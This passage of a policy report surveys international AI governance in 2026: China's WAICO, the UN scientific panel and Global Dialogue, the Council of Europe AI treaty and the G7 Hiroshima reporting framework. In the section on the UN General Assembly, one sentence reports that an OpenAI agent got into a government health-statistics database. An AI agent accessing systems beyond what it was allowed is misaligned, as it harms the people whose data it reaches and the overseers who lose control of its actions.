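WAICO is independent of the United Nations and isn't answerable to any UN body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of the organization's functions is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His presence made it harder to portray WAICO as an attack on the UN, whose own forum on AI governance had first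 met ten days earlier.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The list included 37 countries on 31 July 2026. The later dates come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the regional groupings follow SESEC's, which put Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
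| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's signatories have nearly half the world's population. The real share is closer to 40 per cent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. China is also the only signatory with AI developers near the frontier, so the other signatories add little to what China could do alone on rules for the most capable models.

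Only five of the 19 countries in the G20 signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. None of the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) signed, nor did India, South Korea, Australia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Turkey or Argentina.

Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. Most BRICS members signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not. He argues that the EU will never be interested because it already has binding AI rules. That reason is weak, since China and Vietnam also have binding AI rules and signed anyway. European governments are more likely to stay away because they distrust China's leadership or see little they need from the organisation.

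None of the eleven countries that belonged to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance, in February is a WAICO signatory. This is the best evidence in the membership for a division into blocs. But WAICO's signatories do not share a political system. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia hold competitive elections, while Laos, Cuba and Vietnam are one-party states.

### What members get and what they owe

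Xi opened the conference on 17 July by offering 5,000 AI training places over five years to people from developing countries, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. He also announced cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The training offer is modest. Split equally among more than 130 developing countries, it would give each seven or eight places a year, though that could still make a difference in a small ministry with no AI specialists.

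The matching platform could be more useful. Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry wants software that recognises crop diseases from photographs. WAICO could put the ministry in touch with a company or another government that has built such a tool, and perhaps with a lender. But much depends on who compiles the list of suppliers. If it contains mainly Chinese companies, the platform will promote Chinese exports, much as the American AI Exports Program promotes American ones.

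China also presents its open models as a public good, but a government doesn't need to join WAICO to download them. Members might get help installing and adapting a model, which is often harder than downloading it.

China has promised less on computing power. Graylin and colleagues list access to computing power among WAICO's aims, but the pledges they report from Xi's speech cover training and cooperation centres, not chips. China itself is short of advanced chips. Engineers in Shanghai described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones, and Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign hardware located abroad.

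In return, members owe an annual contribution and little else. The articles that Magliveras describes don't oblige them to change a law, buy Chinese products or refuse American ones. He thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding guidelines without a further treaty. If so, a two-thirds majority might be able to bind a member that had voted against them. For now the agreement is broad but requires little of members, although unlike the summit declarations it is a treaty.

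Some signatories have not committed to using only Chinese technology. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, and Chinese state loans paid for it. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT commission, told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a national model that local start-ups can build with either American or Chinese technology. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

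They have good reason to be careful, because China could also restrict its offer. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no pressure to close their models, so the plan may be narrow or still in dispute. A government that has already downloaded a model would keep it, but might not get the next version. Foreign users of American AI lost access more abruptly in June, when Washington cut them off from two of Anthropic's models.

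### Does WAICO export China's own rules?

China regulates AI through several separate measures. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Interim measures from August 2023 make companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public responsible for prohibited content their systems produce, and require a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images and sound have needed labels. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added general provisions on AI in January 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Triolo, a contributor, sees this changing as Chinese institutes develop tests for advanced models. But he found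 little public evidence that the most capable institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

WAICO does not require its members to adopt China's domestic AI rules. The 2023 measures do not cover services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Vietnam and Brazil are both signatories, but Vietnam's AI law and Brazil's bill resemble the EU's AI Act much more than they resemble Chinese rules.

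Technical standards are a more likely route for Chinese influence. One of WAICO's functions is to align members' governance rules and technical standards, and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards first among WAICO's main functions. If members agreed on a method for testing medical AI systems that closely followed Chinese practice, Chinese companies would already comply, while a Kenyan or European competitor would have to repeat its tests. Chinese suppliers would then have an advantage even though no government had copied a Chinese law.

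Capelouto reports that Chinese companies have already helped to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries then adopted. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers supported, so other countries may accept a standard that China drafts. China did not need WAICO in either case, although it would face less opposition in an organisation without the United States, Japan or the EU.

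Governments that use Chinese models could also get answers shaped by China's content rules. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that studies chip policy with an assistant built on DeepSeek and gets answers that reflect Beijing's position on Taiwan. But he also cites the analyst Samm Sacks, who argues that some Chinese models answer questions abroad that they might block inside China, and that users can change the restrictions because the models are open. A government needs skilled engineers to do this, and one that joined WAICO because it lacks them may not notice the problem.

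### A rival bloc or a development body

The US State Department told Capelouto that China's AI diplomacy begins with partnership and leads to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure". Xi's speech in Shanghai gave some support to such criticism. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", plainly meaning the United States, and promised to align global rules and standards through WAICO.

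Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also think WAICO could anchor a second pole in AI governance, though they describe this more sympathetically. They scored fifteen bodies and texts on how much each emphasises seven kinds of principle, giving each 0, ½ or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

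WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's panel and dialogue 0. But the formula exaggerates the contrast because it treats development and safety as opposites. A body that fully emphasised all five would score +1. The study also predates the signed agreement, which lists dealing with AI risks as one of its four purposes.

Their other comparisons are more useful. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI defined it around shared democratic values, while WAICO admits states regardless of their politics. They also scored each text from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasises closing the gap between rich and poor countries. Six of the eight Western-led texts scored 0 and none scored 2, so developing countries had reason to feel that those bodies neglected them. But the texts from UNESCO, the African Union and the UN's new AI bodies all scored 2, so China was not alone in addressing the gap.

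China could have put its money and training places into the UN's proposed AI fund, where other countries would have had more say over them, but it created an organisation in Shanghai instead. This is the strongest argument that China wants more than development. The United States made a similar choice when it tied its financing to American exports.

Alvin Graylin, who wrote the collection's assessment of WAICO, concludes that the rivalry reading is right about China's intent and the development reading about the substance. That fits the evidence so far, since the agreement doesn't force anyone to choose a side and no WAICO rule yet contradicts one made elsewhere. This could change once the organisation starts work on standards. The Council can admit non-members as observers, which Graylin recommends as an alternative to a boycott with fewer drawbacks. An observer from Japan or the EU would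 have no vote, but might see a conflicting standard while members could still change it.

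## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 UN members, and a panel of 40 experts who supply it with evidence. Countries can take part without joining a new organisation like WAICO. Supporters think the two bodies could connect the summits, laws and alliances that governments have built separately, while critics expect little from a forum that cannot make rules.

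### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, at the UN in September 2024. A UN advisory group had just recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and governments promised both a panel and a dialogue in the Compact. They also called for compatible technical standards and voluntary funding to help developing countries build AI capacity. The Compact left most of the details open, and diplomats in New York spent months negotiating them, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

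The result was a resolution of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | All UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation, share experience, and consider how national approaches could work together |
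| Output | One report a year, and shorter briefs when needed | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Main limit | May not prescribe policy | Meets for up to two days a year and cannot adopt rules |

The panel and the Global Dialogue may not deal with military AI, and neither can give orders to governments, companies or other UN agencies. The resolution only "encourages" UN agencies to consider the two bodies' work.

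The resolution passed without a vote. The United States could have demanded one, as it did that same morning for an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, where it cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its position on AI soon hardened. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States spoke out in opposition at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch on 25 September 2025.

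### Choosing forty experts

The secretary-general selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the resolution allows. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the committee behind India's AI guidelines, is also a member.

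Governments had argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke recalls that the developing countries he negotiated for wanted to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Under the final resolution, governments vote on the list of members but have no control over the reports.

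At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, governments approve summaries line by line, and a full assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel can publish every year partly because no government has to approve its text. But it started without rules for selecting evidence or settling disagreements, so its members have to write their own. Oweke doubts that they can stay fully independent of industry, because four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies.

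The General Assembly voted on the panel's members on 12 February 2026, eight days before Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to run a state-owned bank.

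American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Washington was isolated, but the other governments were only approving a list of names, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they would accept rules based on the panel's findings.

### What the first report says

The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after about three months' work. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

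The panel's main argument is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to regulate AI well, but they may be too late to act by the time they have it. For example, the panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continues, by the time a government finishes a two-year study of these systems, they will be able to handle tasks between 11 and 64 times as long.

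The panel also reports that few countries have any influence over the technology. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The UN's trade and development agency found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count predates the Dialogue, which was meant to include those countries.

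Some of the evidence supports letting countries regulate differently. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The comparison is rough, however, because the American figure covers only that age group.

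The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that few of them measure whether they work. It also wrote that some countries' AI laws have "fundamentally contradictory rules", citing Stanford University's AI Index. It does not name the rules, so this claim, like the similar one by Kurtz and Krawiecka, needs clause-by-clause proof.

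The panel calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. It started from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale, so its view is weak evidence that the UN is the right place for these talks.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel has not shown how it protects its independence. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, but the panel's report contains no declarations by individual members. Tucker and colleagues also think the panel smoothed over disagreements that it was supposed to record. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and they are not hostile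 to the idea of one, since Dignum sat on the advisory group that recommended it.

### The overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments commissioned. The UN panel's report cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that governance instruments are fragmented. Governments therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

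The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is narrower and more technical than the UN panel's work, covering only general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel has representatives from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UN panel also covers jobs, farming, schools, languages and human rights, and it answers to the whole General Assembly.

A sensible division of labour would have the safety report examine frontier models in depth and the UN panel explain what the findings mean for countries with few specialists. Nobody has formally assigned these roles. Merging the report and the panel would probably not win over the United States, which declined to back the safety report and voted against the panel's members.

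The panel is the UN's only standing body with a mandate to assess the science of AI regularly, though the Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, considers it redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already work on the same subjects. The panel can work quickly. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents that described in detail the attack on Hugging Face that July.

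### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, the Dialogue drew more governments than any of the AI summits did.

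The organisers had collected views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps to explain why texts that governments write on their own, such as the New Delhi Declaration, focus far more on access than on danger.

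On the first morning the panel presented its report, and ministers and other guests made speeches. Participants then divided into sessions on AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. A government representative and a participant from outside government co-chaired each session. Gabon's digital minister and a co-founder of an AI company co-chaired the one transcribed in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*.

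Estonia's president told that session how his country had brought AI into its schools. It trained teachers first, started with the upper secondary years, and worked with OpenAI and Google on a version that discusses a problem with pupils instead of giving them the answer. Another education minister could copy this without an international agreement. Exchanges like this are much of what the General Assembly asked the Dialogue to provide.

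Every country had an equal seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but some experts had more difficulty getting there. Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, reports that African representatives complained of high visa refusal rates that keep their specialists out of such meetings.

The United States took part in the Dialogue five months after calling it an overreach. Its representative, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and working with industry as a full partner. In June, a State Department official had said that the United States opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

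China took almost the opposite position. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance and emphasised capacity-building (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Yet ten days later China signed the agreement for WAICO, which is outside the UN.

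### What the co-chairs heard and what lawyers missed

The Dialogue did not adopt a declaration. Its official result is an 18-page summary that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. The Xinhua report *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) attributes a call for a global system to the meeting as a whole, but the call came from individual speakers such as Guterres.

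The co-chairs saw governments and other participants converging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

1. AI is promising for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
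4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Governments did not negotiate or approve this list. Few would object to anything on it, but the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

The speeches make the third point look doubtful. Three legal scholars read the written statements for EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and found that the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom. Turkey's and Japan's statements did not mention human rights either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The scholars concluded that a rights-based approach divides governments.

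However, governments that leave rights out of a speech may still support them. Uruguay's delegation delivered both its own statement and the Group of 77's, and only its own mentioned human rights. A bloc that size tends to say only what all its members accept. Japan belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, whose 41 member countries used the Dialogue to call for AI governance based on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The statements still show that many governments rank rights below access to technology, which the scholars identified as the one common theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments.

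### From Geneva to New York

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

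On 16 October, the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must hold talks in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, a harder job than that of their predecessors, who only had to summarise what they heard. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they use the panel's work to guide the talks.

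The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether and how both bodies continue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion at Brookings, where participants thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution provides for annual meetings but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. The Dialogue's future is therefore uncertain, though more than 500 of the written submissions asked for it to continue.

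### Can the UN bring the other forums together?

The best argument for the UN is its membership. China isn't in the network of AI safety institutes, no G7 country has joined WAICO, and most African governments did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration. All of these countries can compare their rules at the Dialogue, and the General Assembly put the compatibility of national approaches on its agenda. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) goes further and argues that the UN should lead global AI governance. One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested a more modest role, in which the UN would coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without writing new frameworks.

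The UN has trouble coordinating even its own agencies. Richardson describes hundreds of AI tools scattered across them, some of them duplicates, and a new online hub to help people find them. Oweke writes that agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations. Four UN bodies share the Dialogue's secretariat. Another body, the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, held its first meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue ended. It brings heads of state together with executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon.

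Universal membership also makes it harder to agree on anything demanding. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that inclusiveness gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but can limit governments to what all of them will accept. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

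Defenders of the Dialogue reply that a regular forum shapes expectations even without binding rules. Officials who must explain their AI policy to other governments every year may find it awkward to have none, and may gradually adopt the same terms and standards of evidence. There are small signs of this. The United States sent a speaker to a forum it had objected to, and the panel's September brief gave governments a common account of the Hugging Face attack before ministers discussed frontier AI at the Security Council. But no government is known to have changed a policy because of the Dialogue, and the growth in speeches about AI is probably due more to the technology than to the UN.

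The common understandings due in 2027 will be a better test. If governments only repeat the four points from Geneva, the critics will have a strong case. Agreement on what counts as a serious AI incident would be far more useful, because the EU, California and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing all depend on such a definition. A shared definition would let a regulator in Brazil compare reports from all three. Even the United States might accept one, since its officials have said they are willing to coordinate on real-world harms.

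## The Council of Europe treaty and the G7 reporting framework

Two projects older than the UN Dialogue try to connect national AI rules. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty of principles that each country carries out through its own laws. The G7 countries have a common questionnaire, run by the OECD, in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. By the end of November 2026, companies had filed 60 reports, while the treaty still lacked most of the ratifications it needed.

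### What the treaty requires

The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets common goals and leaves most decisions about how to meet them to each country. The goals are to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Mexico.

| Subject | What a government must do | What it decides for itself |
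|---|---|---|
| Principles | Uphold seven, including equality, privacy, transparency and reliability | Which laws to use |
| Remedies | Let people complain and get enough information to contest a decision | Which authority hears them |
| Risks | Assess and reduce risks to rights, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a pause | Whether to ban anything |
| Oversight | Have an independent body that checks compliance | Its form and powers |
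| Reporting | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that | How much detail to give |

Suppose a welfare office's fraud-detection software wrongly flags a claimant, and she loses her payments. The treaty would require her government to ensure that records of the system exist, that she can learn enough to challenge the decision, and that an authority will hear her complaint. It doesn't set an accuracy standard for the software or a fine for the office. It also has no court, and governments that disagree about the treaty are supposed to negotiate.

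The treaty is therefore binding, but it requires fairly little change from countries that already have strong courts and data protection laws. It would require more from a government that uses AI to allocate benefits or police its streets and gives people no way to appeal.

### Private companies and national security

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a government only has to "address" the risks and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with governments, including that of the United States, that had wanted to leave private companies out.

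Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, includes early declarations by the EU and Ukraine. The EU declared that it would apply the main chapters to private companies through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and didn't specify any. Software companies in Lyon and Kyiv could therefore have very different duties under the same treaty. Even in the EU, much of the AI Act does not yet apply, because the rules for high-risk systems have been postponed.

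A government doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law, including its human rights obligations. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. These exemptions matter in a human rights treaty because an intelligence service that uses facial recognition to follow protesters may do more harm than any hiring software. People in Europe could still turn to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces an older, separate convention, but people in the United States or Japan could not.

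### Who has signed, and whether it is in force

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 15 Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
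| 5 other countries | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| 1 organisation | European Union |

France, Germany and the other EU countries aren't listed separately because the EU signed for all 27 member states. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026.

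The treaty is almost certainly not in force in December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. On 1 September the Dutch record showed only the EU's ratification, which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU isn't a member of the Council, although all its member states are. If four countries had ratified the next day, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest.

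American ratification is very unlikely. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and ratification would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty can take effect without the United States, and ratification by four small European countries would be enough. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but planned to have draft legislation ready for consultation only by the end of 2026.

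### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. By December it had a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. These include looking for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their systems can and can't do, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and supporting technical standards. G7 ministers then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, and the OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose at the Paris summit in February 2025.

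The main outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that the original form had 39 questions in seven sections. The first five sections covered how a company identified risks, how it managed them and kept its systems secure, what it published, who was responsible inside the company, and how it labelled AI-generated content. The last two covered safety research and benefits to society.

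The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits the checks to whether the company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD can remove a company whose conduct contradicts its report, but someone else would probably have to discover the contradiction.

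Companies and other organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, and the OECD had published another 35 by 30 November 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, so 44 have taken part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported twice, Amazon and Cohere once, and Meta and xAI have never reported. The definition of an advanced AI system is broad enough that a preparatory school in South Korea has also reported twice.

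More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to fill in a new version of the form, and the OECD (2026) published their names. Only about 20 of them had a new report online by the end of November, and Mistral AI was not among them. The pledge had no deadline, though the OECD wanted reports by 1 September for its next review, so some may simply be late.

### How good the reports are

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and found them informative but hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on its models. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might therefore find general principles in one report and an account of a single product in the other.

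The answers were also hard to verify. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer by saying it had a policy. Companies described how they attacked their own models to find weaknesses but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the largest developers, despite their resources, relied on links to their own documents, which they can change after the report appears.

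The form seems to have been more useful inside the companies. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, several participants said that filling it in had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, but these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part. Participants also strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, saying it would penalise honesty. This is a reasonable concern, because a company that admits a failure would look worse than one that hides it. Without some comparison, though, a careful company gains little from reporting well.

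The OECD released version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It has more structured questions, separate tracks for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI, and new questions on AI agents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an improvement but points out a large gap, which is that the form still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete it without naming a single risk of its own.

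Their own research suggests that companies left to choose which risks to report will name the more familiar ones. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. The group of developers is small and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. A company may also work on a risk without writing about it. Still, experts in a companion survey had given these developers much of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks.

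Better reporting can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after they were required to publish them in their annual reports. But the Hiroshima form is voluntary, and it has no standard unit, like the tonne of carbon dioxide, for comparing one company's report with another's.

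### How OECD wording reached other rules

The OECD has probably had more influence through its vocabulary than through its questionnaire. Its 2019 AI Principles, which it updated in 2024, call for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The G20, which includes China, India and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the 2019 version within weeks of its release.

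The principles came with a definition of an AI system, which the OECD revised in November 2023. In the revised version, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The requirement to infer excludes a program that rejects every loan applicant below an income fixed by the bank, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote, but includes one that works out from thousands of past loans who is likely to repay.

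The treaty's drafters took over this definition almost word for word. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, defined AI by a list of programming techniques, which would have needed constant updating. EU lawmakers replaced the list with the OECD's core wording, and the final act's introduction says that the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The Hiroshima form relies on the same idea of a system that infers.

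Because the treaty and the EU act share a definition, a developer that has established that its product is an AI system under the act will rarely need to repeat the analysis for a country that follows the treaty. It still has to find out what each country requires of such systems.

The questionnaire could also link separate governance efforts. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to use it to report progress on their New Delhi promises, and the section on benefits to society would be a natural place to do so. Of the eleven signatories that the consultancy names, six have completed the questionnaire at least once. Meta and the four Indian companies have not, although Indian companies are eligible and Infosys, a large technology firm, has reported twice.

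Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* uses the Hiroshima form as an example of how AI governance can stay coherent without a single set of rules. A company could describe its risk management once, then build on that description to meet the EU act's transparency duties. So far this saves work but has no legal effect, since the OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

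### Are they clubs of rich democracies?

The reporting framework fits this description well. These are the organisations on the OECD's list at the end of November 2026:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
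| India | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel, Luxembourg, Romania | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 44 |

Five G7 countries account for 37 of the 44 organisations. Infosys is the only organisation from outside the rich world, and none is from Africa, Latin America or China. Even within the G7, participation seems to depend on who is promoting the form. France went from no reports to ten in the year it chaired the group, while Britain and Italy still have none.

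This is partly because a company can report only if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are ineligible.

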